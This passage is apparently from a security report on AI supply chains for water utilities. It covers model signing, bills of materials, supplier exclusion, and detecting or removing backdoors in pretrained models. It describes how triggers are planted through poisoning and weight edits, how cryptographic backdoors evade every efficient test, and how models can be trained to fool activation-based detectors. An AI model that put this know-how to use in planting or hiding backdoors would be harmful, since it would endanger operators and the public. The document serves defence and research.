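4. The program checks the signature with the developer's public key, which reveals nothing about the private one.

Developers can also sign through Sigstore, a free service that replaces the long-lived key with a short-lived certificate tied to a login, such as a company email account. It records each signature in a public log, so a company can notice if somebody signs in its name. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows, the person checking a model has to enter the identity of the signer they expect. Otherwise, a malicious model could pass the check because an attacker had signed it with their own account.

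Maruseac and colleagues want developers to sign models during training, and users to check the signature every time they use a model. Practice falls well short of this. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the chip company NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that customers have to set up the signature check themselves when they download one. Hugging Face has long let users sign their changes to models. But according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), it did not publish the users' keys at the time, so outsiders had to trust the site to say whether a signature was valid.

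No one seems to have counted how many public models are signed. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.9 billion public changes to ordinary code, and the signers tended to be security-conscious developers. The share for models may well be lower, since the tools are newer.

Some publishers also sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings around a model. The attack works when the signature covers only the weights. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent it, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

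### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose an attacker gets into the company that trains the detector's base model and adds a few thousand false records to the training data. The model learns to treat a certain rhythm in the pressure as normal, whatever else the readings show. The developer doesn't notice and signs the finished model. The vendor downloads it, recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. The poisoned model passes both checks, because they prove only that nobody has changed the files since the developer signed them.

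The vendor then trains the model further and signs the result with its own key. The utility can check the vendor's signature but not the developer's, because the weights are now different. If the hidden behaviour survives the vendor's training, the utility installs a backdoored model with a valid signature.

Signatures protect against many of the attacks described in the previous section. If the vendor insists on the original developer's signature, a stranger who registers an abandoned account name cannot substitute another model. A signature also helps after an incident, since it shows who released the bad file. Signatures don't help if the file is compromised before it is signed. In October 2026, for example, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the attackers' version.

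### When the signed file is not the one that runs

Many users never run the file that the developer signed. The detector runs on a small industrial computer, so the vendor may quantize the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. A model with a billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 0.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization changes the file's hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The company that quantized the model can sign the new file, but its signature doesn't prove that the file is a faithful version of the original.

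An outsider could check a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing the results. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of compressed GGUF models on Hugging Face. Of these, 198 contained suitable files, and none recorded enough information for such a check. By comparison, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, come out identical when volunteers rebuild them.

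The missing information is mostly about the computer that did the compression. Small rounding differences can change which compressed values the program selects. In arithmetic with three significant digits, for example, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 is 0 if the computer rounds after multiplying, but 0.0021 if it rounds only at the end. Processors differ in which method they use by default.

The figure of zero out of 198 overstates the problem, because GGUF files have no field for these details. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four Qwen models. They reproduced one using only the published information. When they then turned off the rounding shortcut and copied the precision the publisher had used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. Turning off the shortcut barely changed the quality of the one model they tested. Publishers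 could therefore close most of this gap by recording a few more settings.

A compressed file that closely resembles the expected one may still have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and that a targeted change could escape their statistical check. Requiring an exact match avoids this problem, but a match shows only that the compression was done as claimed, and any poisoning in the original model carries over to the compressed one.

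### Build records

Users can't learn everything they want to know about a model from its signature, as Google (2023) noted when it promoted model signing. A build record adds information about how the file was made. The best-known scheme for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its first level requires that a record exist. At the second, a build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't easily forge it. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the programs that run during the build.

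A build record would have exposed only one of LiteLLM's two compromises. A customer who required a record from the company's official build system would have rejected the malicious packages of March 2026, because that system had not built them. But the system did build the compromised October version, so that version could have come with a genuine record.

The record of the detector's yearly retraining could list the training settings and the hashes of the base model, the training program and the pressure records. The utility could then confirm that the vendor used the records it was sent. But if an intruder had already relabelled bursts as normal in the utility's historian, the hash would still match, because the utility would have sent the poisoned records. The utility also cannot easily repeat the training to check the result, for the reasons given in the previous section.

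Such records are still unusual for models. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which proposes a system for producing them, reports that most mainstream training platforms create no cryptographic evidence during training, so users have to trust the developer.

### AI bills of materials

An ordinary SBOM helps an operator respond quickly when someone reports a flawed version of a software library, because the operator can search its SBOMs instead of examining every machine. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, as the two widely adopted formats. Both now have fields for AI, but *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found that neither explicitly provided for some useful security evidence, such as the results of attacks on the running model.

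The G7 countries have tried to agree on what an AI bill of materials should contain. They published a concept in 2025, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, and a list of minimum elements in May 2026. The list (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) sorts 50 elements into seven groups: the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The elements include the model's predecessor, its hash, the origin of its training data, and where the system sends data. The list is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), thinks it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act.

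CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, covers all software and adds no fields for AI. Its minimum includes indirect components as well as direct ones, which is more than the Cyber Resilience Act requires. Its most useful rule for a buyer is that an SBOM's author must say whether missing information is unknown or withheld. A vendor can reveal a withheld base model's name under a confidentiality agreement, but not knowing the name is a more serious problem.

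For the burst detector, sold under the name PumpGuard 4, a shortened bill might look like this:

| Element | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Author and date | The vendor, 1 December 2026, with signature | Complete |
| System and version | PumpGuard 4.2 | Complete |
| Intended use | Detecting bursts from pressure readings | Complete |
| Hash of the delivered weights | A SHA-256 value | Complete |
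| Predecessor model | "Open-weight time-series model" | Name withheld |
| Hash of the predecessor | None | Unknown, because the vendor did not keep the original file |
| Predecessor's training data | "Public time series" | Details unknown |
| Further training data | Pressure records from several utilities | Utilities' names withheld |
| Hash of the further training data | None | Unknown |
| Software | 70 packages with version numbers | Complete for direct components only |
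| Data flow | Sensors to detector to pump controller | Omits the vendor's maintenance connection |
| Security metrics | "Robust to 0.05 bar" | Test method missing |

With this document, the utility could find out within minutes whether its detector contains one of the malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, at least if the vendor uses the library directly. It could not find out whether a second vendor's detector uses the same base model. The data flow entry is the most worrying because it looks complete, so the utility would have less reason to ask about an omitted remote connection than about a blank field.

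### How complete are the bills?

There is often too little public information to fill in such a document. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Twenty of the 100 points are for basic format fields, which every generated bill contained.

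| Information | Share of bills that contained it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |

Almost every bill had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions went beyond filler text. Some of the gaps may come from the tool. The intended-use field was empty in all 97,940 bills, though many developers explain what their models are for, so the tool probably missed this information. The study also measured what a program can extract from public pages, and a vendor under contract could write a much better bill by hand.

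A complete bill of materials could still be wrong. CISA does not include checks on accuracy and completeness in its minimum elements, and it suggests that buyers use tools to look for unlisted components in the finished program. These tools can recognise a software library fairly well but have more difficulty with a base model that the vendor has trained further. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says an AI bill of materials "by itself is not sufficient" and has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. But a scanner that looks for the hash of a poisoned base model would not recognise PumpGuard 4.

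### Why suppliers leave blanks

Vendors have some good reasons for withholding information. Burst detectors may differ mainly in their base model and training data, and a rival that learned which base model a vendor uses could download it too. The vendor may also have promised other utilities not to reveal that it holds their pressure records. The AI Act's duty to make written agreements does not override trade secrets.

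Some vendors also argue that a list of components helps attackers choose a target. This is partly true, but an attacker who buys the same product can often work out what software it contains by examining it. Customers without the list then know less about the product than the attacker does. Giving customers the list under a confidentiality agreement addresses most of the risk.

A better objection is the work needed to keep bills of materials up to date. *AIBoMGen* names manual effort as a significant barrier to this, along with immature tools and competing formats. Cloud services may change several times a day, and CISA accepts that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the provider and the customer. The cloud company could instead give the utility a fixed model version and a new bill whenever that version changes.

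Volunteers who maintain open-source libraries have the strongest case for refusing an operator's demands, because they gave their work away and made no promise to the water utility that uses it. A vendor that earns money from the library is in a better position to examine it, and the Cyber Resilience Act sensibly places the duty of care on the vendor.

### Small utilities with little bargaining power

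Suppose the utility pays €15,000 a year for its detector and asks for an outside review of how the vendor developed it, which would cost €60,000. The vendor would rather lose the customer. If 120 utilities ask together, the review costs €500 per utility and the vendor has €1.8 million a year at stake. Water associations could organise this and write one questionnaire so that the vendor doesn't have to answer 120.

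The cloud company is harder to influence. Even 120 small utilities together would hardly matter to a company with millions of customers, and it will usually offer them its standard terms. DORA helps banks here, because a cloud company that refuses the required clauses cannot properly serve the critical functions of any bank in the EU. Legislators could give water and energy operators similar rights. The objection is that suppliers would pass on the cost or stop selling to small customers, and a utility that can't buy a detector loses its early warning of bursts.

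The Cyber Resilience Act should help somewhat, because once the vendor has to make an SBOM for the authorities, sending a customer a copy takes almost no extra work. The utility should ask for the copy before it signs the purchase contract, since it loses most of its influence afterwards.

A small utility should also ask for less. If it can get only a few promises, the most valuable are probably the right to switch the detector off, notice of dangerous behaviour, and the hash of every version, with a warning before each change. These are easy for the vendor to provide and reveal no trade secrets. The name of the base model would come next. A utility that has kept its pressure switch and manual procedures can also refuse to buy, which may be its best bargaining position.

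### Should operators exclude suppliers by country?

An operator that cannot check a model may decide to avoid suppliers from countries it distrusts. CISA reminds operators that foreign suppliers may have to obey their governments even when this harms the customer. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would turn such concerns into binding rules for 18 critical sectors.

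Under the proposal, the Commission would assess supply chain risks and flag countries of concern. According to JD Supra's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience*, suppliers based in those countries could then count as high-risk. Organisations covered by NIS2 would have to keep these suppliers' components out of their key digital systems and phase out any already there. Mondaq's *European Commission Announces New Cybersecurity Package* reports fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Bird & Bird's *EU Cybersecurity Act Proposal* notes that operators might have to withdraw products already in use if the EU reclassifies a supplier.

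A small utility can apply a country rule without AI specialists. The rule also addresses the case where technical evidence is weakest, which is a developer deliberately adding a backdoor. Such a developer would sign the model, keep a tidy build record and fill in the bill of materials. Judging each model on evidence requires a way to find behaviour that the developer wants to conceal, even if it seems fairer than a country rule.

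On the other hand, the attacks in the previous section mostly involved criminals, stolen passwords and impostors, and a ban on a country's suppliers would have stopped few of them. A ban is also hard to apply to downloaded weights. The utility may not know that its detector contains them, and even if the vendor is honest about it, it is debatable how much further training a Chinese model would need before it counted as a German product.

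Excluding suppliers also has drawbacks. A ban on Chinese suppliers would leave European vendors with fewer or weaker open-weight language models and could increase their dependence on American companies. TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers* quotes the Commission as wanting to reduce "undue foreign interference and critical dependencies", but for AI these aims may conflict. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 Proposal*, describes the plan as an example of growing sector-specific trade barriers, to which other countries might respond with their own.

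The case for exclusion is much stronger when the supplier keeps a connection to the plant. If a company hosts the model, sends updates or has a maintenance account, its government could order it to do harm at any time, and a clean test from the previous year would not protect the plant. Weights that the utility runs on its own isolated computer cannot change after delivery, so a hostile developer would have to plant a backdoor before delivery, without knowing which pumping station would use it. An operator therefore has more reason to consider evidence about the particular model when it runs the weights this way, starting with a requirement that the vendor name the model.

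## Can a hidden backdoor in a pretrained model be found?

If the vendor names the base model and hands over the burst detector's weights, a specialist can look for a backdoor and has a good chance of finding a simple one. But nobody can yet certify that a large model has no backdoor, and certain kinds of backdoor are provably undetectable by any practical test.

### How a backdoor gets in

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average error on the training examples. If some examples pair a trigger with a wrong answer, the model can lower its error by learning to give that answer whenever the trigger appears. It still does the normal task well because it learns that task from the remaining examples. An attacker with access to the finished weights can also add a backdoor without touching the original data. They can train the model a little further on triggered examples, or edit some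 weights directly, and then replace the file.

Accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the trigger almost never occurs in the test data. Suppose the detector looks at the last 40 minutes of pressure, and the trigger is one particular sequence of small rises and falls, one per minute. There are 2⁴⁰ such sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. If the utility tests a million random ones, its chance of meeting the trigger is

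10⁶ / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000009

or about one in a million. At one new sequence a minute, the trigger would turn up by accident about once in two million years. Someone who can open and close a hydrant could produce it in 40 minutes.

Real backdoors are often less exact than this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest language model they tested, a single token (a word or word fragment) from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If the detector's backdoor tolerated mistakes in up to four of the 40 minutes, 102,091 sequences would set it off, and a million random tests would have about a 9% chance of hitting one. Random testing would still be a poor method, but a search that starts near the trigger can succeed because it doesn't need an exact match.

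### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters much more than their share of it. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%. The study's team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

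Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had read over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Reaching 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

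Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Gibberish is also fairly harmless, since control room staff would notice it at once. Teaching a model to play down chlorine alarms in fluent English may take more poisoned examples. In smaller experiments, the team used fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, to plant a more dangerous backdoor. It made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the team increased Llama's clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

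The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters or for a model that processes pressure readings instead of text. It also does not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

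Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models of up to 24 billion parameters with language-switching triggers from pretraining, so such backdoors can work in models above 13 billion parameters. They did not test how few documents are needed to create one.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how much of an attack survives later training. The attack used comments in public discussions to make models favour one answer over another, without a trigger. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured answer 74% of the time, compared with 55% for a clean one. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the difference from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4. In models ten to twenty times larger, less than 15% of the effect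 survived. This is mildly reassuring, but even the larger models are tiny by current standards. Later training also has more chances to correct a bias that appears in ordinary answers than a backdoor whose trigger never comes up.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input. Anyone with the company's secret key can change any input slightly so that the model gives the wrong answer.

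The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. The company adds a small circuit that treats part of each input, such as the last digits of the pressure readings, as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's normal answer. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester could send inputs for years without setting off the backdoor. Seeing some triggered inputs would not help the tester make new ones.

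This version works for any classifier. It requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

A tester with the weights might notice the signature circuit, though they still couldn't find an input that activates it. The white-box version removes even this clue. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, the tester now gets every parameter and the training data, and still cannot tell the model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple types of network. One of them computes

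*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

An honest trainer draws *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and then fits only the weights *wᵢ* to the data. A dishonest trainer draws the *gᵢ* from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret direction *k*. Adding *k* to the input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, this changes the sign of every term, and therefore of the answer.

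To tell these numbers from random ones, a tester would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer, including a quantum one. But anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and get *k*.

### Does the theorem apply to models in use?

The black-box version applies to the burst detector, which is a classifier. If the vendor let the utility query the detector but not see its weights, no amount of testing could rule out this kind of backdoor.

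The white-box version is further from practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this version covers single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, while modern models have many layers and get their weights from training. Later researchers extended the result to all neural networks, including language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that is still too slow to use.

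*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends provable undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee, which would hold even if the tester had unlimited computing power. For language models, researchers have built a backdoor that nobody can efficiently trigger without the key, even with access to the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, that design is not fully undetectable to someone who examines the weights.

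*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot get this protection. Suppose 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model to recognise the trigger. A defender with 1,000 such examples can then train a trigger detector the same way. If the trigger is too complicated to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

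The proof is of limited use to a utility, which would need many labelled examples of the trigger and would probably get them only after an attack. Kaneko also deals with reconstructing the trigger rule, which is different from detecting a backdoor. Still, the result shows whom to worry about. The model's developer, the vendor, or someone who breaks into either company could hide a backdoor cryptographically. An intruder who relabels bursts in the utility's historian can plant a backdoor but can't hide it that way.

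### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The work draws on random self-reducibility, a property of some problems that lets a user work out the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs.

The simple burst score from the earlier proof, 40*d*₁ + 20*d*₂, has this property. For pressure drops of 1.0 and 0.8 bar, the correct score is 56. The utility adds random amounts to these drops, say 0.3 and 0.5, and enters 1.3 and 1.3 into the model instead of the original drops. A clean model returns 78. The utility then enters 0.3 and 0.5 alone, gets 22, and subtracts this from 78 to get 56. If the random amounts are large enough, neither input contains the attacker's trigger, so the backdoor does not activate.

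The method doesn't need the weights, but it works only if the true relationship between inputs and answers has a suitable structure. Real bursts don't follow a formula this simple, which is why the utility needs a neural network.

A cruder defence is to run the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and average the answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this neutralises any backdoor whose trigger is much smaller than the noise, if the correct answer does not change sharply between similar inputs. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and too much noise would make the detector miss real bursts.

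### What the TrojAI programme found

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on finding backdoors. The organisers trained large sets of models, planted backdoors in some, and had competing teams submit detectors to run on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

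The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model change its answers in a suspicious way. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Type of model | Date of round | Best AUC from trigger inversion |
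|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Network security | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks because the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. In a question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors hardly affected the detectors.

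A weak backdoor can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If a rhythm in the water pressure fools the detector 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success.

Some teams instead looked for statistical oddities in the weights, without running the model. This is fast and works best on small models, so it might suit a burst detector. But the tester needs a reference set of similar models, and few vendors have dozens of clean and deliberately poisoned burst detectors.

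False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can have natural backdoors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a scanner can't easily distinguish this shortcut from sabotage. The distinction may not matter much to the utility, because a detector that reliably misses bursts when the pressure follows an odd rhythm needs fixing whether or not anybody planted the flaw.

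Reese and colleagues also found that detectors often fit the models in one round too closely, and that differences in training settings could cause detection errors. The programme did not cover AI agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem.

### Scanners for language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise the data used to poison them:

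1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, which often includes pieces of its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts candidate strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the candidate while reading the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual ones.
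4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produces insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. By the formula used earlier for clean trials, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

The detection rate is also hard to generalise, because all 41 models in the fixed-sentence test, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, had the same trigger and response. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the backdoor to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.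 Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

A clean scan is still useful. Suppose 1% of the models that a vendor might download have a backdoor of the kind the scanner can find. If the scanner misses five out of every 41 such backdoors and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers the probability of such a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. It barely changes the probability of a backdoor of a kind that the scanner always misses.

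*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can give useful hints about a backdoor's trigger without finding the exact one. For a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a human tester could have used them as a starting point for further guesses.

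### Looking inside the model

Other methods examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave, although their training examples did not contain the trigger.

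Detection results depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Reese and colleagues' probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the poisoned examples put the bad response right after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response came at a random point later. The probes had learned from examples of the backdoor in action, which a utility wouldn't have.

A probe can also miss a backdoor by testing for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Language probes still classified the text as English through most of the model's layers, so a defence that checked those layers for French would have missed the switch. Lasnier and colleagues found that the components that process such triggers overlap with those that normally control the output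 language. Of the ten most important components of each kind, roughly three to six were the same. Defenders may be able to start their search with these shared components, but the overlap probably also makes the backdoor harder to remove without damaging normal behaviour.

Attackers can train a model to make its activations look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a method that does not depend on activation patterns, and the method detected triggered inputs perfectly in a model trained to evade activation-based detectors. This kind of tool checks each input as it arrives, so it could warn the utility during an attack, but it can't show that a model has no backdoor before installation.

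### Comparing a model with its base

If the vendor still has the base model, a tester can subtract that model's weights from the detector's and examine only what the vendor's training changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) used such differences to search for triggers. Its original method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a smaller step size than the others. When corrected for the size of the changes, the method flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run.

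Six clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. More importantly, the comparison can reveal only a backdoor that someone added after the base model was trained. If the base model already had the backdoor, subtracting its weights removes the evidence. The comparison also requires the original file, which the PumpGuard 4 vendor had not kept, according to the shortened bill of materials.

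*BackFlush* (2026) tests for a hidden backdoor by planting a new one. A model that already has a backdoor learns the new one more easily, so its error on the new task is lower from the start. The published test of this effect used a model with only 1 billion parameters.

### What a customer can test on a hosted model

The control room's language model runs on a cloud company's servers, so the utility cannot use most of these methods:

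| Method | What the tester needs | Can the utility use it on the hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | No |
| Statistical analysis of weights | Weights and similar models for reference | No |
| Activation probes | Access to activations, often also examples of the backdoor at work | No |
| Comparison with the base model | Both sets of weights | No |
| Test prompts | Only the ability to ask questions | Yes, if it can guess something close to the trigger |
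| Checks on explanations | Questions, answers and normal examples | Yes, for some classification tasks |

Guessing the trigger is the main difficulty with test prompts. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested six small add-ons to a language model with a set of possible triggers. For the add-ons with the strongest backdoors, at least one phrase worked every time, while no phrase worked more than 2% of the time on a clean add-on. The set included the real trigger, but strong backdoors also reacted to several other phrases, so a tester might not need to guess it exactly.

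*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) audits language models that classify text, without using their weights. It looks for changes in how well the text supports the model's explanation of its answer. The main comparison set the alarm threshold so that 5% of normal inputs would trigger it. At that rate, if a utility used the model to sort 40 contractor reports a day, staff would have to check about two false alarms daily.

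The cloud company could run the weight-based tests itself or let an outside auditor run them. The utility could ask for the results, the model version tested, and the kinds of backdoor the tests covered. But the company's own report would provide little assurance if the company were the attacker or had been compromised.

### Retraining and fine-tuning

The surest way to avoid a backdoor in the base model is to use a detector that isn't built on it. The vendor could train a small one from random weights on the utility's records and simulated bursts. This removes the base model's developer from the supply chain, but the vendor, or an intruder who has altered the records, could still introduce a backdoor. The small model may also be less accurate, because it starts without the base model's general knowledge of time series.

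Fine-tuning on clean data is cheaper and less reliable. *BackFlush* reports reducing the success rate of several kinds of trigger from 95–99% to below 1% without much harm to the model's writing. But Microsoft notes that Anthropic's researchers tried a range of safety training methods on backdoored models and couldn't remove the backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious developer can build a network that ordinary gradient-based training doesn't change at all. The developer might protect only the part that contains the backdoor, because a vendor would notice if the whole network learned nothing.

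*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning itself activated the backdoor. Such a model behaves well when the vendor first tests it and misbehaves only after the vendor fine-tunes it, so the vendor should repeat its security tests on the finished detector.

Removal can also damage a clean model. In one TrojAI test on image classifiers, a simple method that deleted suspicious weights still let attacks succeed 24% of the time and left clean models with a score of only 0.51 for normal accuracy. A more sophisticated method, which corrected activations while the model ran, reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept the score for clean models at 0.98. Its designers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

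### Comparing independent models

The utility could run a second detector from another vendor, trained on different data. A secret trigger in one would probably not affect the other, so a disagreement would be a reason to send someone to look. This works only if the two vendors started from different base models.

The utility can let either detector raise a warning, which guards against hidden bursts, and still require both to agree before the pumps slow down, which guards against faked ones. An attacker would then have to fool both detectors to succeed at either attack. At the false alarm rate assumed earlier, false warnings would rise from about 53 a year to about 105, or two a week, if the detectors' errors never coincided. A control room can probably handle that many.

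A second language model is less useful for comparison because two clean models often word their advice differently or disagree for harmless reasons. Staff could limit the comparison to questions with short answers, such as whether an alarm requires immediate action.

### Restricting inputs and effects

Many triggers depend on details the model doesn't need. If the detector still works with readings rounded to the nearest 0.1 bar, rounding will erase much of a trigger made of 0.02-bar rises and falls. Averaging the readings over several minutes would also blur a trigger's rhythm, though it would delay the detection of real bursts. Neither method stops an attacker who can change the pressure by half a bar with a hydrant, but a change that large is easier to detect with other instruments.

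For the language model, the utility could replace contractors' free-form reports with a form that has fixed choices and number fields. An attacker would then have far fewer places to put a strange phrase, but the trigger could still be an ordinary combination of values, such as a certain pump number with a certain date.

The utility can also limit the damage a backdoor could do. In the fallback design described earlier, the flow meter has to confirm a burst before the pumps slow down, so a trigger that causes false alarms would do little by itself. A trigger that hides real bursts is more dangerous, because the pressure switch catches only large ones. The utility could cover part of that gap without relying on the detector by comparing the water it pumps each night with the water its customers' meters record.

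## When must an AI failure be reported, to whom and how fast?

A backdoor or a training mistake that passes every check may go unnoticed until it cuts off the water. Staff then have to restore the supply, and in the EU they must also warn the authorities within 24 hours. In the US, a water utility may not have to report the failure to the cybersecurity authorities if no one attacked it.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports to whom | Deadlines | Is an attacker necessary? |
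|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Operator to the national CSIRT or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month | No |
| CER Directive | An incident that significantly disrupts an essential service, or could | Critical operator to the national authority | 24 hours, then a detailed report within a month | No |
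| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Provider to the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| DORA | A major technology incident | Financial firm to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major and 24 hours after noticing it; 72 hours later; a month later | No |
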